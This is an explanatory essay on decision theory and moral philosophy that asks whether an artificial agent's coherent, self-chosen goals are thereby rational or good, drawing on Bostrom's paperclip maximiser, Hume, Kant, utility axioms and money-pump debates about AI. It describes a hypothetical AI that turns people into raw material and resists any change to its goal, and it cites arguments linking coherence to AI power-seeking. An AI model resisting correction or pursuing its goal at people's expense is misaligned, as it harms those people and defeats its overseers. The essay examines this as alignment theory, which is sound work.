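# Does Goal Coherence Make an Artificial Agent's Self-Chosen Values Rational or Good?

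## Three questions about an agent that chooses its own goals

The paperclip maximiser is an imaginary artificial agent whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom devised it to illustrate his argument, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), that a superintelligence, a machine that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, need not have humanlike motives. In his story, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the machine's goals. The machine then turns first the Earth and later growing parts of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal. The *paperclip maximizer* page on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, explains that paperclips suit the example because nobody is likely to build such a machine and few people have feelings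 about paperclips.

Now change one detail. Suppose that the programmers leave the agent's ultimate goal open. The agent looks over the various things it is inclined to care about, notices that some of them conflict, drops or adjusts those, and after long deliberation settles on paperclips. It checks the result for inconsistencies, finds none, and gets to work. (Whether an agent could really choose its ultimate goal in this way, and what it would be reasoning from, is a hard problem that later sections take up.)

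In Bostrom's version, the machine goes wrong because its goal is not the one its programmers meant to give it. That explanation does not apply to an agent that chooses its own goals. If its goal is a mistake, the mistake must lie in the agent's reasoning or in the goal itself. There may also be no mistake, even though everyone else has good reason to be afraid.

Three questions about this agent are easy to run together:

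- Does it pursue its goal well?
- Does it have reason to have that goal?
- Is the goal morally good?

The question of skill is the easiest to answer. An agent that melted down finished paperclips to heat the factory would be doing badly by its own standards, and an engineer could point this out without having an opinion on whether paperclips are valuable. The question of reasons is whether anything counts in favour of devoting oneself to paperclips at all. The moral question concerns everyone else, since the agent's plan treats them as raw material.

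Two examples show that the answers to these questions can differ. A donor who gives everything to famine relief through a fraudulent charity has an admirable goal but pursues it badly. The philosopher John Rawls imagined a man who wants nothing more than to count blades of grass. Piper cites this case in *Hume on Rational Final Ends* as a goal that seems irrational in some sense that still needs explaining. The man may count flawlessly, and he hurts nobody, so if something is wrong with his goal, it is neither incompetence nor wickedness. Whether he has reason to pursue the goal is therefore a separate question.

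The word "good" tends to blur these questions, because a good goal may be one that is worth pursuing or one that is morally right. Learning the cello is worth pursuing, though hardly anyone thinks that morality demands it. A goal worth pursuing is one that an agent has reason to have, so this sense of "good" belongs with the question of reasons. Whether the goal is morally right is a separate question, at least until someone shows that the two senses coincide.

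### Goals and kinds of rationality

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps to achieve another goal. The standard everyday example comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his 1751 book on morals. If you ask a man why he exercises, he will say that he wants to keep his health. If you ask why he wants health, he will say that sickness is painful. If you ask why he hates pain, he can give no further reason. Exercise is an instrumental goal and avoiding pain is a final one. Hume added that the man might instead say he needs health for his work, work for money and money for pleasure, but that this chain also has to stop, because people cannot want everything for the sake of something else. For the maximiser, mines and factories are instrumental goals and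 paperclips are the final goal.

A self-chosen goal is a final goal that an agent adopts or revises through its own deliberation, rather than one its designers fixed. For example, a woman who thinks about how to spend her retirement and takes up the cello for its own sake has a self-chosen goal, whereas she did not acquire her aversion to pain through deliberation.

"Rational" is more ambiguous, because philosophers use it in at least three senses. One is instrumental rationality, which means taking suitable steps toward whatever goals one has, as when someone sets an alarm to catch an early train.

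Structural rationality is having attitudes (beliefs, preferences, intentions) that fit together, whatever they are about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of a person who intends to shop for groceries today and believes that this requires getting on the bike now, but does not intend to get on the bike. These attitudes clash whether or not the person needs groceries, and people who disagree about whether a goal is worth pursuing can still agree that there is a clash. Structural rationality also covers consistency among beliefs and order among preferences. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water should prefer tea to water. Decision theorists build on conditions like this last one when they represent an agent's preferences by a utility function, the subject of the next section.

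Substantive rationality is responding correctly to the reasons there are, including reasons for and against having a given goal. A man who bets his life savings on a horse race may have entirely consistent attitudes, but people who call him irrational mean that he had strong reasons not to do it.

Coherence also does not guarantee success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a woman who wants a gin and tonic and mixes one from a bottle of petrol that she believes is gin. Her intentions and beliefs are consistent, but she will not get her drink because pursuing a goal well also takes accurate beliefs. Likewise, a paperclip maximiser with consistent preferences would not make many paperclips if its beliefs about steel were false.

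Philosophers disagree about this vocabulary. Fogal and Worsnip, in *Which Reasons?*, defend a deep distinction between structural rationality, or coherence, and substantive rationality, which they also call reasonableness. Other philosophers reserve the word "rationality" for coherence alone, and some think that the distinction does not hold. Those who reserve the word for coherence still recognise a separate question about what a person's reasons support, so the choice of label matters little for the paperclip agent.

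The question of what could be a reason for a goal matters much more. Suppose a madman wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that pressing a certain button will start one. On a desire-based theory, an agent's reasons depend on what would best satisfy its strongest present desires for things it wants for their own sake, so he ought to press it. On a value-based theory, reasons for ultimate ends depend on what is valuable independently of anyone's desires, so he presumably ought not to. The maximiser is in the madman's position. Both may be entirely coherent, and the two theories differ on whether they still lack something.

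### Hume and Kant

An older version of this disagreement is between Hume and Immanuel Kant, and most later writers on the subject still define their positions in relation to one or the other.

In "Of the influencing motives of the will", a chapter of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argues that reason alone never produces an action. He gives reason two functions, tracing relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and learning from experience what causes what. A merchant totals an account to find out what sum will settle a debt, but the total doesn't motivate someone who doesn't care about settling it. Likewise, knowing that one thing causes another doesn't motivate anyone who is indifferent to both. Hume infers that reason can never oppose a desire either, since only a contrary impulse can hold back an impulse, and reason alone can't produce one. He therefore writes that reason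 "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", where "passions" includes desires as well as emotions.

Hume's second argument was that a passion cannot conflict with the truth. A belief, such as the belief that a bottle holds gin, is a kind of copy of the world and can be inaccurate. Hume thought a passion copies nothing, any more than being thirsty or over five feet tall does. He allowed that people may loosely call a passion unreasonable when it rests on belief in something that does not exist, or when the person misjudges causes and picks means that will not work. Even then, the fault strictly lies in the judgement. Where neither error is present, reason can neither justify nor condemn the passion, so Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason "to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching ...".

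If the altered maximiser wanted paperclips because it believed that they feel pleasure, learning that they don't would end the desire, just as a craving for a fruit stops once someone learns that it tastes bad. But if it simply wants paperclips, there is nothing for reason to correct. Its long deliberation may have improved its beliefs and plans, but on Hume's account reasoning alone could not have produced the desire.

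Hume still took wickedness seriously. He traced moral judgement to sentiment, in particular to a feeling for the happiness of mankind and a resentment of its misery. A spectator with those feelings would condemn the maximiser without finding anything contrary to reason in it. In *Hume's Ethics*, Millican (2023) stresses that Hume was not a moral sceptic and gave reason a large part in working out moral principles. "Humean" usually refers to the view that reason chooses means but not final ends, but it is best taken as naming a position Hume inspired, because there is real doubt about whether he held it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many interpreters read him as more radical, a sceptic about every kind of practical reason, because he denied that it is contrary to reason even to prefer what one admits is one's lesser good.

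Kant accepted that reason guides the choice of means, but denied that this is all it does. In *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he distinguished two kinds of imperative, or command. A hypothetical imperative prescribes an action as the means to something one wills, so it no longer binds anyone who gives up that end. Rules of skill are imperatives of this kind. Kant wrote that a physician's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's for reliably killing one are on a par, since each serves its purpose perfectly and the question of "whether the end is rational and good" does not arise. He thought that parents commonly have their children learn many skills that might serve some purpose or other, but neglect to train their judgement about which purposes have any value.

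A categorical imperative, by contrast, binds people whatever they want. Kant held that there is only one, which he stated in several ways. In one version, people must act only on principles that they could will everyone to follow as a law. Another version concerns ends. Kant argued that the ends people choose as they please have only relative worth, because their worth depends on somebody's desires. Rational beings, however, exist as ends in themselves, so nobody may treat a person merely as a means.

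More than a decade later, in *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics* (1797), Kant named two ends that reason requires everyone to have: one's own perfection, meaning the development of one's abilities and moral character, and the happiness of others. He argued that if reason required no ends, every end would count only as a means to some other, and no command could be unconditional. He also wrote that other people can force me to do things that serve their purposes, but they cannot force me to make those purposes mine: "I can have no end except of my own making". If that is right, the poisoner has chosen his end as surely as the physician has, so the fact that an agent chose its goal does not count in the goal's favor.

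If the maximiser has a rational will in Kant's sense, it fails badly by his standard. It uses up people as material, and the happiness of others is not among its ends. Its conduct would also be irrational, because on Kant's view all immoral action violates a principle that binds every rational agent (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Kant's Moral Philosophy*). Kant also believed that a will acting on an immoral principle contradicts itself, which would make coherence a much more demanding standard than the grocery shopper's. The later discussion of agency and morality considers whether that belief can be defended.

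Does immorality always involve irrationality? Worsnip writes in *Immorality and Irrationality* that this question supposedly divides Kantians from Humeans, and points out that "irrationality" can mean either incoherence or a failure to respond to reasons. He quotes Philippa Foot, who held that a man who rejects morality is guilty "of villainy but not of inconsistency". Someone could agree with Foot that the villain is not inconsistent and still think he is ignoring reasons he has.

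### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis, from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is a modern descendant of the Humean view. According to the thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. The name comes from picturing intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles, where nearly every point represents a possible agent.

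Bostrom's claim resembles Hume's, but it is about which agents are possible, whereas Hume's was about what reason can condemn. By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He avoided the word "rationality" because some philosophers include more in it. He takes his example from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future experiences in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. The man would always choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, and asks the reader to grant only that the man need not be unintelligent, since he could still plan superbly.

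Bostrom extends the point to ethics. Even if there are moral facts that any fully rational agent would grasp and be moved by, an extremely intelligent system might lack the faculty needed to grasp them. A Kantian can therefore accept the orthogonality thesis and still think the paperclip goal is contrary to reason. Whether the thesis is true is a separate dispute, discussed later. Bostrom kept to the thinner notion for a practical reason. He wanted to work out what different kinds of system would do, and a system may be very powerful even if it meets no standard of reasonableness.

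## Coherent preferences and the utility function

Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water can number the drinks 3, 2 and 1, so that a higher number marks a drink she likes better. The numbers 300, 20 and 1 would do equally well, because only their order matters. Such numbers are enough for choosing from a menu but not for choosing between gambles, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows. Suppose one coin toss leads to outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another to outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, which seems to favour the first toss. But if only the order matters, we can relabel the 5 as a 10, and then the second toss has the higher average, 5.

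In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, each outcome can be given a number so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher probability-weighted average. This numbering is the agent's utility function, and meeting the conditions is the standard formal meaning of "coherent preferences".

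### The four axioms

The theory is about preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. For example, moving onto a boat that has a 50% chance of being seaworthy is a lottery, and a certain outcome is a lottery with a probability of 100%. A ≽ B means that the agent likes A at least as much as B, A ≻ B means that it prefers A to B, and A ∼ B means that it is indifferent between them. pA + (1−p)B stands for a lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise.

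The first axiom, completeness, requires that the agent can compare any two lotteries, so that for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. A traveller who would be equally happy with a window seat or an aisle seat satisfies it, because indifference counts as a comparison. In *Decision Theory*, Thoma takes a harder case from Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a young man must choose between caring for his sick mother and joining the French Resistance. He may think about it for a long time and still neither prefer one option nor find the two equally good. If so, his preferences are incomplete.

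Transitivity requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. A car buyer can break this rule by judging each pair of cars on whatever feature stands out. She prefers the second car to the first because it is faster, the third to the second because it is safer, and the first to the third because it is prettier. Her preferences form a cycle, so no assignment of numbers to the cars can always give the higher number to the one she prefers.

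Continuity requires that if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between B and a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise, written pA + (1−p)C ∼ B. Suppose A is gaining $10, B is gaining nothing and C is dying. Many people insist that they would not risk their lives for $10 at any odds. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, which carries a tiny chance of death.

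Independence requires the agent to ignore whatever two lotteries have in common. For any C and any p greater than 0, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C. Suppose a diner prefers lamb to fish, and a coin toss will decide whether he gets dinner or nothing. He should still prefer lamb, since the dish makes no difference if he gets nothing.

This list is slightly more recent than the theorem. Fishburn and Wakker, in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, found that von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated independence explicitly, and that its absence caused great confusion. It first appeared in print in 1950, in separate papers by Jacob Marschak and John Nash in the same issue of a journal. Two years later Edmond Malinvaud explained how von Neumann and Morgenstern had assumed it implicitly. They had treated all the lotteries that an agent likes equally as a single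 item, so swapping one of them for another inside a larger gamble could not change anything, which is a form of independence.

The theorem holds whether or not rationality requires all four axioms, a disputed question covered in the next section.

### What the theorem proves

The expected utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the lottery L yields outcome O₁ with probability p₁, O₂ with probability p₂ and so on, then

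EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + … + pₙ·u(Oₙ).

By the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u such that, for any two lotteries L and M, L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M). The function is unique except for its scale and zero point. If u works, so does u′ = a·u + b for any positive number a and any number b, and no other function does. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. They put zero in different places and use degrees of different sizes, but the warmer of two days has the higher temperature on both scales.

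One half of the theorem is easy to see. An agent that ranks lotteries by a number has complete and transitive preferences, because one of any two numbers is at least as large as the other, and "at least as large as" is transitive. The other two axioms follow from simple arithmetic.

The harder half of the proof builds the utility function from the preferences. The agent's best outcome gets utility 1 and its worst gets 0. By continuity, the agent is indifferent between any outcome in between and some gamble between the best and the worst. The outcome's utility is the probability of the best outcome in that gamble. By independence, the agent doesn't mind if this gamble replaces the outcome inside a larger lottery. Replacing every intermediate outcome this way reduces any lottery to a single gamble between the best and worst outcomes, assuming the agent handles gambles within gambles by ordinary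 probability, so that half a chance of half a chance is a quarter. The agent prefers whichever lottery gives the higher overall chance of the best outcome, and that chance is the lottery's expected utility.

Here is the method at work on three outcomes. An agent prefers A to B and B to C, and it is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. Set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. Since B is exactly as good as the gamble,

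u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

The agent now faces two gambles that it has never considered. The first gives a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C, so its expected utility is 0.6. The second gives an 80% chance of B and a 20% chance of C, so its expected utility is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If the agent satisfies the axioms, it will prefer the first gamble. The same preference follows without the formula, because B is as good as a 70% chance of A, so an 80% chance of B is as good as a 56% chance of A, which is worse than a 60% chance of A.

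Changing the scale does not change the prediction. With u′ = 4u + 1, the three outcomes get 5, 3.8 and 1, and the two gambles get 3.4 and 3.24. B's original figure of 0.7 means that B is 70% of the way up from C to A, as measured by the risks the agent will accept. It does not mean that B is 70% as good as A, because the ratio of B's number to A's depends on the scale and here changes from 0.7 to 0.76.

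The axioms rule out some preferences that many people have. In the early 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais devised a problem of the following kind. Someone will draw one of a hundred numbered tickets, and four lotteries pay out as follows:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L₂ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L₃ | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
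| L₄ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L₂ to L₁ because its payoff is certain, but prefer L₃ to L₄ because they will probably get nothing either way and might as well try for the larger prize. No utility function fits both preferences. Once we cancel the terms that each pair of lotteries shares, the first preference requires 0.34·u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33·u($2,500) + 0.01·u($0), and the second requires it to be smaller. So if outcomes are described as sums of money, the claim that an agent maximises expected utility is a substantive one, and it is false of many people.

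### Turning every preference around

Multiplying the utility function of any agent that satisfies the axioms by −1 reverses its ranking of lotteries, because every expected utility changes sign. The agent in the example would then prefer C to B and B to A. Offered the same two gambles, it would compare expected utilities of −0.6 and −0.56 and take the second.

This reversed agent is as coherent as the original. It maximises the expected value of −u, and by the theorem any such agent satisfies all four axioms. The axioms can also be checked one at a time. The reversed agent can compare any two lotteries that the original could, and a transitive order is still transitive when reversed. B is still exactly as good as a 70% chance of A with a 30% chance of C, so continuity holds at the same probability as before. Independence holds because both of the comparisons it links are reversed. The function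 −u is not just u on a new scale, since a change of scale multiplies by a positive number.

Suppose that the first agent works to feed as many people as possible. Its reverse works to starve as many as possible, and there is nothing in its preferences for a decision theorist to correct. If satisfying the axioms showed that a goal was good, it would show that both of these goals were good. If it showed that an agent had reason to pursue its goal, both agents would have reason to pursue theirs. Two goals that satisfy a test equally well cannot get different marks from it, so coherence in this sense cannot rank goals. (Reversal makes no difference to an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. That agent satisfies the axioms as well, so coherence does not even require caring about anything.)

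Reversing an agent's goals is one of many ways to change them without making the agent less coherent. Any assignment of numbers to outcomes is the utility function of some possible coherent agent. Ten outcomes can be ranked from best to worst, without ties, in more than 3.6 million ways, and a coherent agent could have any of these rankings. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) studies what an agent would do when nobody knows its final goals by imagining that its utility function is drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. He can do this because he treats expected utility maximisation as an assumption about instrumental rationality that is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes.

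Decision theorists generally accept this limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes decision theory as a minimal account of rationality, which sets aside the question of which desires are appropriate. Thoma concludes that anyone who thinks some ends are irrational in themselves will find expected utility theory incomplete at best.

The theorem takes probabilities as given, but real agents usually have to estimate them. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit, for example, has to judge how likely bad weather is. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a similar theorem for such cases, which starts from an agent's preferences and derives both a utility function and a set of probabilities that represent its beliefs. Reversing all the preferences leaves them coherent in this theorem too, so the agent that feeds people and the agent that starves them can agree about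 every fact and still want opposite things.

Judgements about goals can enter the formal theory at one place, the description of outcomes. Suppose an agent prefers b to a, c to b, and a to c. These preferences are circular, but the circle disappears if "a when the alternative is b" and "a when the alternative is c" count as different outcomes. If outcomes could always be divided this way, transitivity would rule out no preferences. Thoma reviews several proposals for restricting such divisions. John Broome would count two outcomes as different only if it is not irrational to prefer one to the other. Philip Pettit would count them as different if and only if they differ in some quality that the agent cares about.

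The choice between these rules matters for strange goals. Parfit's man chooses agony next Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. Because he cares about the day, Pettit's rule treats a pain on Tuesday and the same pain on Wednesday as different outcomes, and his preferences can be coherent. On Broome's rule, if caring about the day is irrational, they are the same outcome. The man then contradicts himself, because he prefers agony to mild pain when the agony falls on a Tuesday and mild pain to agony the rest of the week. But this makes him incoherent only if we first judge that the day of the week is no reason to prefer one pain to another. Someone who makes that judgement has already decided that his preference is unreasonable, so the axioms add little.

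### Describing preferences and aiming at a number

The theorem proves that a suitable function exists, but the agent need not have that function in its head or ever calculate an average. Some machines do literally contain their function, such as a chess program that scores each position and picks the move leading to the highest score. As far as anyone knows, the tea drinker has no such function in her head, though her choices among drinks may fit one just as well.

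Philosophers disagree about which of these is what "utility" really means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, one can treat utility as basic and let it determine what to prefer, or treat preferences as basic and derive utility from them. Thoma calls the first position realism and the second constructivism. Realists take utility to be a psychological quantity, usually the strength of the agent's desires, while constructivists take it to be only a convenient summary of the agent's preferences. On the constructivist view, the woman's choice of tea can't be explained by tea's higher utility, because tea gets the higher number only because she prefers it.

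Thoma illustrates the difference with a decision about whether to live on a boat for a year. Living on a sound boat has a utility of 200, living on a leaky one 20 and staying at home 100, and the chance that the boat is sound is 50%. The boat's expected utility is then 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, which is higher than that of staying at home. Suppose that the person stays at home anyway. A realist can say that she has made a mistake, because her desires had those strengths regardless of what she went on to prefer. A constructivist can't say this, because if the person really prefers to stay, the numbers were a wrong description of her preferences. A constructivist can demand only that her preferences satisfy the axioms. The theory is therefore mainly about having coherent ends for constructivists, and it is straightforwardly about taking good means to those ends only for realists.

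This affects even the question of skill, the easiest of the three questions about the paperclip agent. Imagine a machine that strongly desires paperclips but has a wiring fault that makes it always choose the option leading to the fewest. Its choices fit a utility function perfectly. A constructivist who goes by those choices will call it an efficient destroyer of paperclips. A realist will say that it wants to make paperclips and is very bad at it. If the realist is right that what the machine wants is a separate fact from the pattern of its choices, then coherent choices do not guarantee even that an agent is pursuing its own goal well. Thoma similarly argues that the theorem does not by itself show that an expected utility function captures what the agent really desires, because the same preferences may also fit some other kind of representation.

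The phrase "an agent that chooses its own utility function" is ambiguous in the same way. It might mean that the agent writes a new scoring rule into its own program, or that it comes to prefer different things, which a different function then describes even though the agent computes no score. An agent that does use a score need not want the score itself. The chess program, for example, uses its score to find good moves.

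### Why maximising utility need not be selfish

The word "utility" can mislead because early utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, who held that actions are right insofar as they promote happiness, used it for pleasure and the absence of pain. If it meant that in decision theory, a rational agent would always have to seek its own pleasure and could never accept less pleasure for itself to make someone else happy. Thoma gives this as one reason why modern realists speak of desire instead. A person can strongly desire that a stranger recover from an illness, and act on that desire, without expecting to enjoy the result.

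The axioms don't require utility to depend on the agent's own welfare. The utility of an outcome might depend only on how many people have enough to eat, in which case the agent will give away its own dinner whenever that feeds more people. Maximising utility need not be good for the agent, either. If the paperclip machine could get more paperclips by melting itself down than by carrying on, it would melt itself down, because that would maximise its expected utility.

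Many consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, hold that people ought to maximise expected moral goodness. They use the same calculation as the theorem, but replace u with the moral goodness of outcomes. They need an ethical argument to establish which outcomes are good, because under the theorem outcomes can have any numerical values.

The axioms fix no common unit of utility between agents, so it would also be a mistake to settle a conflict between the machine and its victims by adding up their utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that two people may have identical preferences over three holidays, and accept the same odds in every gamble among them, even though one would be thrilled with the best holiday and the other would find it only the least bad. Multiplying all of the machine's utilities by a million leaves its preferences unchanged, so a large total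 for paperclips is no evidence that the machine's goal matters more than anyone's life.

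## Whether a rational agent must maximise a utility function

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that an agent satisfies the four axioms if and only if it maximises expected utility, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to do either. An agent with circular preferences might admit that no utility function fits them and still see no reason to want one. The usual response is that such preferences leave the agent worse off by its own standards. The standard argument for this is the money pump, a series of trades that each look attractive to the agent but together leave it poorer.

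### Pumping money out of a cycle

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 unit of money to swap any of the three for one it prefers. It starts with A and 100 units, and a trader makes it three offers.

| Offer | Agent then holds | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | A | 100 |
| C in exchange for A and 1 unit | C | 99 |
| B in exchange for C and 1 unit | B | 98 |
| A in exchange for B and 1 unit | A | 97 |

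The agent has A again, but 3 fewer units of money. Its preferences have not changed, so the trader can repeat the cycle, and after 33 rounds the agent has A and one unit left. This is a bad result for an agent that likes money, whatever anyone thinks of A, B and C.

The example supports transitivity because a trader can't lead an agent with transitive preferences through a cycle of trades. Strictly speaking, it counts only against cyclic preferences. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but has no view about how A compares with C, also violates transitivity. However, it won't pay to exchange A for C, so the trader in the example can't begin the cycle.

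An agent that knows the offers in advance can protect itself by working backwards. If it held B, it would pay for A, so accepting B means ending up with A and 97 units. It would rather have C and 99 units, so it pays 1 unit for C and then refuses B.

A different set of offers makes even an agent with foresight lose. Suppose the agent may take A with 99 units now, or wait. If it waits, it may take B with 100 units, or wait again. If it waits again, it must choose between C and A, each with 100 units. It knows that it would choose C at the end, so in the middle it would take B, which it prefers to C. Because it correctly predicts these choices, it takes A with 99 units at the start, although it could have had A with 100 by waiting twice.

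All this assumes that someone can make the offers, since an agent that never meets such a trader loses nothing. It also assumes that the agent makes each choice by considering only what is still ahead. An agent that kept track of what it had passed up, or made a plan and held to it, might avoid the loss without changing its preferences. The dispute over completeness depends on this second assumption.

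### Preferences with gaps

Writers on AI safety have used money pumps to predict how machines will behave. They argue that an agent that fits no utility function is liable to choose dominated strategies, which are worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. They add that advanced artificial agents will not choose such strategies, and conclude that these agents will maximise expected utility. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, traces this argument to a 2007 paper by Stephen Omohundro. He thinks its first premise is false, because no theorem connects lacking a utility function with choosing dominated strategies.

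He examines the candidate theorems and arguments in turn. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and Savage's theorem link axioms to utility functions and don't mention losses. Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses from sets of bets, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest. Under this theorem, a policy for acting on observations is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility under some suitable assignment of probabilities. But the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences.

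Thornley thinks an agent can do without the completeness axiom. He distinguishes indifference from what he calls a preferential gap. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars each will prefer whichever pot gets an eleventh dollar. But she may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. In that case she has a preferential gap, which completeness forbids. Having to choose doesn't remove the gap, because she can pick arbitrarily and still have no preference after the dollar is added.

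A money pump for completeness is meant to show that the gap in her preferences can cost her money. Let A be the egg with $10, A− the egg with $9, and B the album. She prefers A to A− and has no preference between B and either of them. She starts with A, and a dealer offers her B for it. Her preferences don't rule out the trade, so she may accept. The dealer then offers A− for B, and she may accept that too, which would leave her with the egg and $1 less than she started with.

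However, she did not have to accept. The agent with circular preferences wanted each swap, whereas this dealer relies on her accepting swaps she has no desire to make and ending up with a loss. Thornley suggests a simple rule to prevent this, under which an agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. She turned A down when she gave it up for the album. Since A− is worse than A, she refuses it and keeps the album, which she does not regard as worse than either.

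Thornley proves that the rule never forces her to take something she likes less, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose she turns down X and then has to choose between Y and Z. The rule causes trouble only if it excludes Y for being worse than X and leaves her with Z, which she likes less than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z is also worse than X. She would have foreseen that both later options were worse than X, so she would have taken X.

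John Wentworth, another writer on AI safety, proposed a rule that works less well: agents with gaps should trade only for things they strictly prefer. Someone following it would never give up the egg for the album, so the dealer couldn't cheat her. But if the dealer would next have offered the egg and $11 for the album, she misses out on a dollar by refusing the first swap. Thornley's rule allows her to make both swaps.

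An agent with even one gap in its preferences has no utility function. Such a gap also weakens the case for the other axioms. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book gives a money pump for each of the four axioms, but his pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete.

### Replies to Thornley

Some commenters objected that the post's title only raises a dispute about a word, since a theorem that links sensible-looking principles to a utility function can reasonably be called a coherence theorem. Thornley replied that the argument about AI has a false premise whatever the theorems are called. Another objection was that he attacks a position nobody holds, because an AI could violate an axiom in some trivial case that never arises and otherwise behave exactly like a maximiser. An AI could do that, but a gap in preferences can also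 affect the most important decision of someone's life, as it does for Sartre's young man, who is torn between his mother and the Resistance.

Gustafsson's book contains a more serious challenge. He holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. Once the woman has given up the egg and $10, she can no longer choose them. She has no preference between the album and the egg with $9, so taking the egg with $9 cannot be irrational. Yet the two swaps together plainly are irrational, so the first swap must be the mistake. From this he builds a money pump in which an agent with gaps in its preferences has to lose.

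Thornley's rule violates Gustafsson's principle because it makes a choice depend on an offer that has expired. Two people could hold the same album and face the same offer of the egg with $9, and the rule would let one accept and stop the other only because they had owned different things before. The woman with the album doesn't give up anything she would prefer, since she has no preference for the egg with $9 over the album, and she avoids a sure loss by remembering the earlier offer. Her refusal looks a little like a shareholder's refusal to sell for less than he paid, but such shareholders often give up something they would prefer.

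Gustafsson's principle is even weaker as a basis for predicting what machines will do. The prediction would require advanced agents to actually ignore past offers, and Thornley points out that they have good reason not to. Tarsney assumes expected utility maximisation in his own work on power-seeking, but doubts that optimisation will weed out every other kind of agent by penalising sure losses.

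Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to popularise coherence arguments, asked Thornley for an example of an agent doing something incoherent without being dominated. The essay *Superintelligence isn’t Approximated by a Rational Agent* offers a scientist who searches for alien life for the thrill of discovery, with no idea whether the search will lead to a Nobel Prize or an invasion. This example is unconvincing because a utility function can assign value to the search itself. The essay anticipates this objection, but its answer depends on how finely one divides the scientist's choices.

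When the woman chooses between the egg and the album on separate occasions, she sometimes picks the album and sometimes the egg, and she still does so when the egg comes with an extra dollar. Between two eggs, she always takes the one with the extra dollar. She never accepts anything worse than what she has turned down. No utility function over eggs, albums and dollars fits this pattern, because her random choices would require the egg and the album to have equal utility, and she would then always choose the egg when it came with an extra dollar.

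### Does all behaviour maximise something?

The AI researcher Rohin Shah raised a different objection. He granted that coherent agents maximise expected utility but denied that this reveals much about how they will behave, because any behaviour maximises some utility function if outcomes can be whole histories of the world. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that, whatever an agent does, some utility function rates the resulting history above every other. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates Shah's point with a creature that twitches on the ground. The creature perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to its doing exactly what it does in each situation and 0 to its doing anything else.

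Even the victim of the money pump can be described as maximising a utility function. Perhaps the agent wanted to own A, then C, then B, then A again, and thought 3 units a fair price. People do have preferences like this. Grace mentions someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller ends up back at the start with less money, but the airline hasn't tricked anyone.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces Shah's argument to two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. An agent can therefore maximise a utility function without being goal-directed in the ordinary sense of, roughly, steering towards certain results across many different circumstances. The twitching creature maximises a utility function but doesn't steer towards any result. The paperclip maximiser also maximises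 a utility function, so that can't be what makes it dangerous.

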